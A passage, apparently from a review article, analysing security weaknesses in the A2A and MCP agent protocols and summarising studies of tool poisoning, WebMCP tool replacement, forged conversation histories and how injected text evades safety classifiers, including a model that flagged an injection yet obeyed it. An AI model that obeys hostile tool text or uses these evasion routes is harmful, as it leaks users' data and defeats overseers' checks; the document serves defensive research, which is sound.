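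The state machine seems to help. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, it produced nine candidates in two runs, and all nine failed the same verification. Two runs are a small sample. A complete run of A2ABreak costs about $41 in model fees, so the A2A maintainers could afford to repeat the analysis for every new version of the protocol.

The 11 confirmed weaknesses fall into four of the six stages:

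| Stage | Weakness | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills an agent advertises | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Discovery | The basis for trusting an agent's signing key is incomplete | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | Conversation contexts have no owner | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Task execution | Updates can continue after a client loses access | Confidentiality |
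| Task execution | Nothing protects the integrity of results sent in pieces | Integrity |
| Task execution | Simultaneous requests can make an earlier check out of date | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Task execution | Notifications can go to an unverified web address | Availability, confidentiality |
| Interruption | Requests for authority can grow during a task | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Interruption | The original user's identity is lost between agents | Confidentiality |
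| Interruption | Agents can wait for one another in a circle | Availability |
| Interruption | Paused tasks have no time limit | Availability |

Lotfi and colleagues assign STRIDE categories to all 11, but they don't use the repudiation category. Yet losing the original user's identity would make it harder to establish later who asked for an action.

Lotfi and colleagues examine three of the weaknesses in detail. The first concerns contexts, which in A2A are stored conversations that can continue over several tasks. A2A ties each task to the authenticated client that created it but has no such rule for contexts, and it explicitly lets a client start a new task in an existing context. A client that knows another client's context identifier could therefore receive answers based on the other's history and add misleading material that affects the other's later tasks. The attacker would first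 need to obtain the identifier. How hard that is depends on the product, and Lotfi and colleagues did not test any products. They propose that the server record who owns each context and refuse anyone the owner has not authorised.

The second is the loss of identity between delegation steps. Suppose a user asks a travel agent program to plan a trip. It passes the hotel search to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third. In A2A, each agent can identify only the agent that called it directly. If the third agent needs the user's permission, its request travels back along the chain with no record of where it started. The user sees a request that seems to come from the travel agent program, and a malicious agent in the middle could keep the credential the user supplies. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original user and each delegation, along with credentials that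 only the intended recipient can use.

The third concerns the skills that an agent advertises, which its operator describes in plain text. The operator can sign the description, but the signature only shows who published it, so an agent with no medical ability could advertise itself as a specialist and receive patients' records. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent parties vouch for skills, which would help clients choose competent agents but wouldn't stop a competent agent from stealing data. This is the least convincing of the three as a flaw in the protocol, since a certificate for an online shop doesn't prove that the shop is honest either.

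Lotfi and colleagues also built small formal models for these three weaknesses and used software to search them for violations. The software found a violation in each model under A2A's existing protections, but none with the proposed remedy added. This is good evidence that the reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't show that any deployed agent is vulnerable, since a careful developer may already restrict contexts to their creators.

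Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity findings, which they consider the two most severe, to A2A's maintainers at the Linux Foundation. The project's technical steering committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. The researchers do not say which remedies, if any, the committee has accepted.

### Protocol rules or host responsibility

Critics and maintainers disagree about how much of this the protocol should specify. Maloyan and Namiot want it to require a label on server-written text, leaving hosts no discretion. They anticipate the objection that hosts could add the label themselves, and reply that the specification lets servers use the "user" role without requiring one. Lotfi and colleagues argue more broadly that A2A should have fixed rules on context ownership, delegation records, skill claims and the scope of credentials.

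An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises many internet protocols, goes further and wrongly asserts that the MCP specification has no normative security requirements. For example, the Model Context Protocol security guidance states that proxy servers MUST obtain consent separately for each client. This is to prevent a confused deputy attack, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so this one does not represent the IETF's position.

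MCP's March 2025 specification states, contrary to the critics, that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. This is true for user consent, because a server that receives a tool call cannot tell whether a person approved it. If the protocol added an "approved" field, a careless host could fill it in automatically. A mandatory origin label has the same problem, because the host could drop it before passing the text to the model, or the model could ignore it.

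But a rule can be useful without being self-enforcing. If human review of sampling requests were a MUST, a buyer could reject a host that lacked it, and a tester could record the omission as a failure. The MCP project can apply some of this pressure through its conformance suite, which it uses to grade its official software development kits. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement, a change to the standard cannot become final until the suite contains a matching test. The suite would also have to cover finished hosts before its results could show much about approval screens.

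One way to divide the responsibility is by who has to cooperate for a safeguard to work. A server can check the owner of a context by itself, so a missing rule does less harm where developers are careful. But a delegation record works only if every agent in the chain carries it in the same format. Lotfi and colleagues make this argument for delegation, and it is the best case for a mandatory rule in either study.

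Responsibility for isolating MCP servers from one another is harder to assign. The protocol could require servers to label their output and hosts to keep the labels, but only the host can see the combined context or stop a transfer between servers. Judging by Maloyan and Namiot's own figures, a strict rule would also prevent much of the work that people connect several servers to do.

### The July 2026 redesign

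The July 2026 revision of MCP moved some of these questions into the protocol and others out of it, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. The maintainers wanted large services to be able to run many identical copies of a server and send any request to any copy. Under the old design, a session either tied a client to one copy or required all copies to share session data.

Clients had also never handled sessions consistently. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open as long as they were running. If a shopping server stored a basket under the session, ChatGPT could lose the basket between two calls, while every conversation in a desktop application that kept one session open would share the same basket.

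Removing sessions does have a security benefit. Alexander notes that the session manager in MCP's official Python kit directed requests by the session identifier alone, without checking that the sender had created the session. Another authenticated user who obtained the identifier could take over the session. Connections that use the new version have no sessions, so this attack is impossible on them.

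Few servers seem to have relied on sessions. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% of which did not use the session identifier in their own code. About 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied authentication data to it. The smaller percentages are rough because a language model classified the servers. The new version removed sessions without a transition period, but servers that still need them can stay on an older version, and a client that supports both versions will use the older one with those servers. The old risks will therefore persist as long as those servers remain in use.

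The redesign also forbids a server's list of tools from depending on the connection or changing as a side effect of another request, though the list may still change over time or differ between users with different permissions. A server that swapped a tool's description after a certain number of calls, like the one in the NSA's example of a silent tool change, would probably break this rule. A hostile server would ignore the rule, and a client has no easy way to distinguish a forbidden change from an ordinary update. The rule mainly helps honest developers by making their tool lists more predictable.

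Requests from servers changed more fundamentally. Earlier specifications only recommended that a server limit its requests for input to the time when it is handling a client's call. The new specification requires this, and its message format enforces much of the rule without relying on the host, because a server can no longer send a separate request and must attach its questions to an unfinished result of the call. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, sending a sampling request the old way on a new connection fails with an error.

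This restriction, however, only controls when a server can send a sampling request. A hostile server has to wait until the agent calls one of its tools, which may not take long. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that servers can still send sampling requests inside unfinished results and that the same client code handles them. The server still writes the messages and assigns their roles. A request that arrives during a task the user started may look more legitimate than an unprompted one.

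The protocol also doesn't limit how many times a server can ask. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) warns that a server could keep returning unfinished results forever, and advises developers to cap the number of rounds.

### Why MCP is retiring sampling

The Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate sampling gives low adoption and complexity as its main reasons. Few clients had added the feature since its introduction in November 2024. A proper implementation needed human approval, a way to choose a model, security measures and, later, support for repeated tool calls. The proposal also notes that servers can contact a model provider directly. It lists security as a further benefit of deprecation and calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features it deprecates, because sampling creates opportunities for prompt injection and data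 theft.

The safeguards that made sampling safer also made it harder to build, which probably explains part of its low adoption. Low adoption suggests that Maloyan and Namiot's second weakness affected fewer users than its place in their study implies. The weakness has no fixed end date, because sampling remains fully functional during the deprecation period and its removal will require a separate proposal. Products that use an older version of the protocol can keep the feature even after sampling is removed.

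With sampling, a host could show the user a server's prompt before sending it to the model. Under the suggested replacement, the server contacts a model provider directly, possibly sending data it received through an earlier tool call. This keeps the prompt away from the user's own model, but the host can no longer review it, log it or show it to the user.

None of these changes affects the third weakness that Maloyan and Namiot identified. The new specification has no rule to stop one server's instructions from reaching another server's tools.

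### New duties for server developers

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that the redesign removes several old risks but leaves server developers to build more of the security themselves. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for such systems, but the specification supports their main point.

One new duty concerns the unfinished results, to which a server may attach a block of data called `requestState`. The client must return this data unchanged with its answers so that any copy of the server can continue the work, but a dishonest client might alter it. In Körbächer's example, a server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files. If the client could edit the data, the server might proceed as if the user had already agreed, or might delete different files.

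The specification requires servers to treat the returned data as if an attacker controlled it. If the data affects permissions, access to resources or business logic, the server must detect and reject altered data. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents code in the Python kit that seals the data and verifies the seal. Developers still have to decide how long the data stays valid, whether it can be used more than once and how to manage the keys. Körbächer also recommends tying the data to the user and the original request, so that nobody can reuse one user's confirmation for another user or another action.

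Even a perfect seal proves only that the server issued the notes and that nobody has changed them. The "yes" comes from the client, and the server must trust the client's claim that a person gave it.

Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about the new headers that repeat a request's method and tool name. A gateway that reads only the headers might approve what looks like a harmless request while the body contains a different one. The specification requires servers to reject requests whose headers and body don't match, so this risk applies only to servers that skip the check. Developers can also copy a tool's inputs into headers, which could put a password or personal detail in the logs of every machine that handles the request.

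### State handles

The largest new responsibility is managing state handles, such as the basket number that a shopping server issues. Alexander stresses that the protocol has no concept of a handle. The basket number appears in MCP only as text, first in a result and later in an argument, so the protocol cannot impose rules on it. The proposal offers only non-binding guidance.

The most obvious risk is exposure, because a handle appears in the conversation, whereas a session identifier travelled in a header that never reached the model. Alexander expects handles to turn up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions one agent gives another. The proposal describes this as wider exposure of an existing kind of secret, not a new type of vulnerability. That seems fair given how the Python kit handled session identifiers.

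If a server checks on every call that the user has a right to the handle, a stranger who finds the handle can't use it. Servers without user accounts cannot make this check, so Alexander advises them to generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many to guess. The handles should also expire, because randomness doesn't protect a handle that someone has copied from a log.

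A2A's context identifiers raise the same question of ownership. MCP's documentation instructs developers with authenticated users to check ownership, but Lotfi and colleagues found no rule in A2A that would stop one client from entering another's context.

Having the model carry the handle creates a less obvious risk. Alexander considers that the model might misremember an identifier, or that the host might lose it while summarising a long conversation. According to the proposal, current models already handle file paths and similar identifiers reliably. That addresses these accidents, but the context may also contain text from a hostile tool, which could influence the handle the model chooses.

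The ownership check would not always catch this. Suppose a user has one basket for home and another for the office, and misleading text leads the agent to put an order in the wrong one. The server accepts the call because the handle is valid and the user is allowed to use that basket, but it has no way to check which basket the user meant.

Handles make some investigations easier. Because a handle is an ordinary argument, the host's record of a call shows which basket the agent changed, whereas a session identifier in a header might never have reached that record. But being an ordinary argument also makes a handle hard to protect, because nothing marks a basket number as a handle. Logging software cannot reliably identify which strings to hide, and a host that shortens a conversation cannot identify which ones to keep. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could add such a mark.

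## Experiments with tools that carry hidden instructions

The protocol specifications show that a hostile tool's text can reach a model, but not how often the model will follow instructions in that text. To measure this, researchers connect a test agent to a tool they have made hostile, give the agent an ordinary task and check the outcome. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Some studies count any call to the hostile tool as a success, while others count only attempts in which data reaches the attacker's address, so two studies that both report 30% may describe quite different amounts of harm.

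### MCP compared with direct function calls

Of these experiments, only Maloyan and Namiot's compares tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with equivalent tools connected another way. They adapted 312 scenarios from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of attacks on agents, and added 137 new ones for MCP features such as sampling, for a total of 847. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, and used servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, along with a hostile server built for the experiment. For comparison, the same models called equivalent tools directly, with the same hostile text and an artificial delay to match MCP's. The paper lists the attacker's goals as hijacking the agent, stealing data and persisting into later sessions, but it doesn't define exactly what counted as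 success.

| Route of the attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| From one server to another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling requests | Not applicable | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's headline claim is that MCP raises attack success by 23 to 41%, but the differences in the table run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The claimed range seems to omit the first row and drop the decimals from the next two. Its figures are also percentage points written as percentages. The relative increases are about 53%, 83% and 211%.

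The overall figures are also hard to interpret. The 26.4% without MCP is the simple average of the three rows above it. The same average with MCP would be 53.7%, or 57.1% with sampling included, so the reported 52.8% must use a different weighting, which the paper does not give. The apparent doubling may therefore partly reflect a different mix of attacks.

It is also unclear why MCP makes so much difference. An agent that calls functions directly still puts the output of all its tools in one context, so a lack of isolation between servers cannot by itself explain why attacks from one server to another succeeded three times as often through MCP. The way the test client presented the text to the model may have contributed. Maloyan and Namiot also compare their results with published scores for the original benchmarks, and report an increase of only 7 to 15 points. MCP probably made these agents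 easier to attack, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much.

The experiments also varied the number of servers while keeping one hostile. The attack success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five. A similar rise seems plausible for any agent, since each extra server gives the hostile server more tools to misuse.

### Frameworks and finished products

Most developers connect a model to MCP through an agent framework, a software library that fetches tool definitions, passes them to the model and carries out its calls. A framework could filter hostile text before it reaches the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested whether any frameworks do this.

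The experiment tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and, for comparison, through a plain model interface with no framework. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a valid result in July 2026. Each agent had an honest server with file and web tools, a hostile server, and a folder that contained a made-up secret. An attack counted as successful if the agent opened the secret file, put the secret or the attacker's address into a tool call, or contacted that address. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the valid results, or 22.9%.

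The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in 255 tests, less than 3% of the total. This figure underestimates theft, because in another 1,067 tests the agent called a tool on the hostile server itself. The researchers had built that server to log calls without sending anything further, but a real attacker running it would have received whatever the agent put in the call. On the other hand, in 290 of the successes the agent only opened the file.

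The framework made little difference overall. Without one, the success rate was 25.3%, and eight of the 11 frameworks fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. The three exceptions had causes unrelated to any deliberate defence:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios in which the hostile tool copied an honest one's name.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.
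- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, which may bypass training that relies on the usual format.

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' source code and found none that checked tool descriptions for hostile content. But the averages don't show some of the variation between configurations. With Llama 4 Maverick, attack success rates differed by 36.5 points between the most and least resistant of the nine similar configurations, so a developer who has already chosen a model may still have reason to compare frameworks.

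The route of the attack seemed to matter more. Instructions in tool descriptions worked in 27.2% of tests across 26 scenarios, while text hidden in invisible characters never worked. Attacks through a tool's input fields worked most often, in 51.9% of tests, but judging by the number of tests, this figure probably comes from a single scenario. In a repeat of the whole experiment, the overall success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, although 6.5% of the individual combinations gave a different outcome.

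*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compares finished products. In November 2025, its researchers connected seven clients to a server with poisoned tools and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. The attacks had four goals: reading private files, recording the user's tool use, creating a phishing link and running a downloaded script. The researchers rated an attack "unsafe" if it finished undetected, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limits, and "safe" if the client prevented it. Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. The code editor Cursor received four of the unsafe ratings, and Cline, a coding assistant, received the fifth.

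These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Cursor ran several models under its default settings, while Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Cursor's design from the effect of its models. The paper attributes many of the safe results to the model refusing. According to its notes, Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script when "explicitly instructed". If the user gave that instruction, two of the five unsafe ratings don't measure obedience to a hidden instruction.

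Claude Desktop and Claude Code can be compared more directly because they used the same model. Claude Desktop was safe against file reading and partly vulnerable to activity logging, while Claude Code had the opposite results. The paper gives one rating for each combination, not a success rate, so readers cannot tell whether this reflects a difference between the clients or ordinary variation between runs.

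### Hostile tools that seem useful

A hostile tool can avoid giving the model an obviously suspicious command by presenting itself as a helper for another tool, so that calling it looks like a sensible step in the task. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026, tested whether such helpers could steal or corrupt other tools' data.

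The experiments started with 281 tools from the public collections of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and kept the 66 that could be run without paid accounts or complicated preparation. For each tool, an automated program created a hostile helper tool and tested it in five tasks where the helper was meant to run before the real tool and five where it was meant to run after. The agents used GPT-4o. A real tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in at least one round.

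The helpers inserted themselves into the work of 50 of the 66 tools (75%). They collected data connected with 48 tools (72%) and corrupted the input or output of 45 (68%). In one test, an agent looking for Netflix's share price received Nike's stock symbol.

A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in at least one of ten rounds. This is a low threshold, since an attack with an independent 10% chance of success in each round would meet it for about 65% of tools. The actual success rates were much higher than 10%. Among the LangChain tools that the helpers hijacked, the median was 100% when the helper ran first and 60% when it ran second. For LlamaIndex, the medians were 100% and 80%.

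A more serious limitation is the lack of a comparison with harmless tools. The malicious tools could provide the help they advertised, so an agent might have been equally willing to call a harmless tool with the same description. In that case, the agent's choice was reasonable given what it could see, and the harm came from what the tool did with the data. Better resistance to commands in tool descriptions would not necessarily prevent that harm.

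Li and colleagues also tried the LangChain helpers on two other models. With the helper running first, the success rate was 75.2% on GPT-4o, 57.9% on GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% on Llama 4 Scout. They conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they better understand how the tools fit together. However, their program had created and refined the helpers using GPT-4o, which may have favoured attacks on that model. Llama 4 Scout also often made invalid tool calls, so its low rate may partly reflect poor tool use rather than better security.

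Lee and colleagues tested how an attacker who controls an outside script on a page could exploit WebMCP, where the page's tools can change during a visit. The agents had four tasks: saving a research article, emailing a sales report, completing an online purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker. Each percentage appears to come from 40 runs, the number reported for one of the Claude results.

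| Change to the page's tools | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a real tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Taking a real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Adding a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Adding a tool with a very long misleading description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
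| Combining methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| Adding a neutral tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The comparison with the neutral tool shows that agents didn't call a tool just because it had been added to the page. The attacker had to replace something the agent needed or give the agent a reason to use the new tool.

Replacing a tool worked so well because the agent called the right tool by its expected name, so a more careful model would have little to notice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Lee and colleagues tested as older models, also failed every time. In a separate test, replacing the tool before the agent started always worked, but replacing it after the agent had fetched the list of tools never did.

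Some newer models resisted misleading descriptions better than older ones. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74% against the two older models to 59% against the three newer ones. It fell from 75% to 38% against Claude models but rose slightly, from 72% to 78%, against OpenAI's. Only the newer group included a Gemini model, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

Results for individual parts of a tool definition are less reliable. Marking a hostile tool as "read-only" produced an average attack success rate of 87% in one test and 6% in another. The two tests used different tool names and tasks, and each model's success rate in the first was a multiple of 20%, which suggests very few runs. Lee and colleagues used a software substitute for the browser's WebMCP feature, so the attacks might work differently in Chrome.

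Users would probably notice many of the replacement attacks because the task usually failed. Lee and colleagues point out that the failures came from how they built the hostile tools, and that a real attacker could return a convincing answer. Agents still completed most tasks when attacked through misleading descriptions. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a later study with 80 runs per condition, undefended agents completed 66 tasks during one type of attack and 61 with no attack. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a finished purchase is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

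### How well current models resist

The largest differences in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment were between models. Their results with no added defences included:

| Model | Successful attacks / valid tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
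| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted hostile instructions much better than its older ones, but Mistral's Large 3 obeyed them about twice as often as Large 2. Being recent or large therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist them.

The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 are hard to interpret because Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each agent completed its task without an attack. These older models may have recognised the hostile instructions, or they may have been bad at using the tools, as Llama 4 Scout was in Li and colleagues' tests. Poor tool use is a less likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description.

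In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model flagged the text as a prompt injection and then made the requested call anyway. Software that treats such a warning as proof that the agent is safe would miss some successful attacks.

Developers also report improvement. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, partly on the basis of a new benchmark. In June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5, from the same generation as Fable 5, had achieved the best result yet on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, gives success rates of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 for attacks that adapted to the model in coding tasks. These rates are close to Shaikh and Montaruli's, though the tests were too different for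 the closeness to mean much. Both sets of results put Fable 5 ahead of Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's results vary by type of tool. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness with connectors, OpenAI's links to outside services, but 0.910 with function calls. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 11 succeeded through function calls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly reports that GPT-5.6 resists direct injection better but still depends on outside controls when the hostile text arrives indirectly. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

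Given these results, the experiments on 2024 models are mostly of historical interest. Maloyan and Namiot's 52.8% is a poor estimate for an agent running on Fable 5. It may be less outdated for some other products, since two models in the 2026 table still failed more than 40% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still mean a high risk if an attacker can try many times. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

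1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*

This gives about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time. Independent attempts would have reached that rate after about eight tries. Some test scenarios were probably easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed, so repeating them added little.

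The same report gives a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. This is a good result, but the true rate may not be zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 1.5% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

An attacker can also reach many agents with one piece of text. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned search result and each has a 0.4% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 40. This number is the same even if the agents' responses are correlated, although correlation can change the probability of at least one success.

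### From test results to real risk

All these experiments begin with a hostile tool or script already in place, so they measure the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent has access to it, not the chance that an agent encounters one. If one agent in 1,000 connected to a hostile tool and 20% of those attacks succeeded, the attacker would compromise one agent in 5,000. Experiments of this kind could provide only the 20% figure, because estimating how common hostile tools are requires data from real servers and users.

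Most of the tests also leave out the user. Shaikh and Montaruli's software submitted each task and recorded the result automatically, with nobody present to question strange tool calls. Lee and colleagues ran no user study either. Requiring users to approve each call could prevent some of these attacks, but it would make little difference for those who routinely click "allow". In the comparison of finished products, the researchers operated the clients themselves. Because they had planted the attacks, their tests can't show how easily an ordinary user would notice one.

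Real attackers may also choose different methods and goals. Researchers favour tests in which the attacker tries to steal a secret, because a planted secret is easy to recognise when it arrives. An attacker might prefer to alter a recommendation slightly, which these tests would often miss. Most of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios used techniques that were already public, so developers may have trained their models to resist similar attacks.

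Attackers can also revise their tools after a failure. When Li and colleagues let their program refine its helpers for six target tools, the success rate rose for five of them, in one case from 0% to 44%. That target would have appeared completely resistant in a test that used a fixed set of attacks.

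## How an altered conversation history affects safety filters

Text from a hostile tool stays in the conversation history, which the model and some safety filters reread as a record of what has happened. The altered history can mislead a filter in three ways.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of holiday photos and keep the originals. The conversation history might later contain a false turn in which the user agrees to delete the originals. It might lack the instruction to keep them, perhaps because the host shortened a long conversation. Or it might include a web page's advice to delete originals under the "user" role, as if the user had written it. All three errors make a deletion look more acceptable than it is.

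### Adding text and replacing history

Any tool can add text to the context through its results, but the user's real words remain, so a check can still compare the new text with them. Replacing history means changing or removing turns that the host has already stored, which an MCP server normally can't do. An attacker would need access to the host, to a session that several parties share (as could happen with A2A's ownerless contexts), or to a memory store, the database in which an agent keeps notes for later sessions.

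*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. In eight of them, which about 8,000 websites used, the visitor's browser sent the conversation history with each new message, and the plugin didn't check it for changes. A visitor could alter the chatbot's earlier answers and, in seven of the eight, add messages under the system role. The other nine plugins kept the history on a server, with the model provider or within a continuous connection. The developer of the most popular plugin fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

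The official guidance for Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, warns that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. It advises building that history only from the application's own records or from storage that only the application can write to. History from anywhere else may contain invented tool results that would mislead the model. In the Python version, some supplied history can make the agent run a tool without calling the model first, which bypasses the model's trained refusals. The developers provide code that prevents this, but they stress that it doesn't make the rest of the history safe.

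Memory makes the line between adding and replacing text less sharp. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct memory injection, in which an attacker edits the stored records, from indirect injection, in which an attacker without access to the store plants text in a conversation and the agent saves it. According to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), one early attack on agent memory required direct access to the store, while another required only the ability to send the agent queries. Several research groups have since shown that an attacker only needs to control something the agent reads. A tool that can only add text may therefore affect what the agent later reads about its own past.

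### Four kinds of filter

The errors that follow from a bad record depend on which parts of it a filter reads and who can write to those parts.

| Filter | What it reads | Who can write to that | If a past turn is false | If a past turn is missing | If a past turn has the wrong source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | The whole context | The user, the host, every connected tool and anything that writes to memory | The model may treat a refused request as already settled | The model may ignore a limit the user set | The model may give a tool's words the authority of the user or developer |
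| Classifier on single messages | One message or tool result | Whoever wrote that message | No direct effect, but the filter won't notice the false turn | No direct effect, but the filter can't judge a message that depends on earlier ones | The filter may apply the wrong rules to the message |
| Classifier on the whole conversation | All or selected parts of the stored conversation | The host and anyone who can change the history, plus tools if the filter reads their results | The filter may find consent that nobody gave | The filter may miss a prohibition or block what the user requested | The filter may count a tool's words as the user's consent |
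| Human approval prompt | The action on the screen | The host, with details from the model or a tool | The user may remember what really happened, but another reviewer won't | The reviewer may not know why the agent proposed the action | The reviewer may trust a request from the wrong program |

### Trained refusals

Model providers train their models to keep system messages private. Kaya and colleagues tested how well this works on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they only asked for the system message, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. When they also added a message to the conversation history, 56% revealed it if the added message had the system role, and 55% if it had the assistant role.

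The added message contained instructions that the simple request lacked, so the role can't explain the whole difference. To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers gave 11 models the same kind of instruction under different roles in a laboratory test. Claude Sonnet 4 misused a notification tool in all 30 runs when the instruction was in an assistant message, and in none of the 30 when it was in a user message. It never revealed its system message or wrote off-topic code under either role. The three Gemini models misused the tool almost every time regardless of role, so labeling the message's role accurately would not have protected them.

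A stricter system message helped with some tasks. Its explicit ban on writing code cut the average success rate of requests for code from 59% to 15% when the instructions were in assistant messages. The same system message gave no protection against misuse of the notification tool.

Models can also resist a false history. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas et al., 2026) tested three models in 1,500 conversations of 15 turns each. At the fifth turn, the researchers introduced a false claim about a subject such as mathematics or geography. GPT-5.4 Mini never accepted one. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's own earlier answer with the false claim, the model accepted it in 0.1% of its later answers. When they instead added the claim to the new prompt, presented as a verified document, the rate was 68.2%, even though the model's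 correct answer was still in the conversation. Of the Gemini conversations that went wrong, 26.1% had not returned to the correct fact by the end.

In this experiment, adding text with an impressive source did far more harm than replacing the conversation history. But the models could compare these claims with what they had learned in training. A model can't learn from training whether a particular user agreed to delete some photos, so a false record of consent may be much harder to resist.

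### Classifiers on single messages

A classifier here is a model that labels text or actions as acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that scans each tool result before it enters the context of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning to the context. A false history can't mislead a classifier that reads only the new text, but that classifier also can't detect a turn that someone changed in storage, because the turn never arrives as a tool result.

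In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested four standard defences against prompt injection on conversations with an altered history. These defences flagged only 10% of the altered conversations, but 35% to 50% of harmless ones. The defences did flag every conversation that contained an explicit order to accept a false claim, which is closer to the attacks they were designed to catch.

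A false claim can also arrive in pieces. When Giovanny and colleagues split claims into individually harmless fragments, none of their checks flagged anything in 120 sessions. The models accepted the combined claim less than half the time. The researchers also cite work by Lin and colleagues on agent memory, in which six-fragment attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time and two-fragment attacks 43.8%.

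### Classifiers on the whole conversation

A classifier that reads the whole conversation could catch some of these combinations, but it would also read more text that an attacker may have written. Claude Code has a second classifier, which decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results because hostile text enters through them, and the agent's own messages because the agent might argue that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it.

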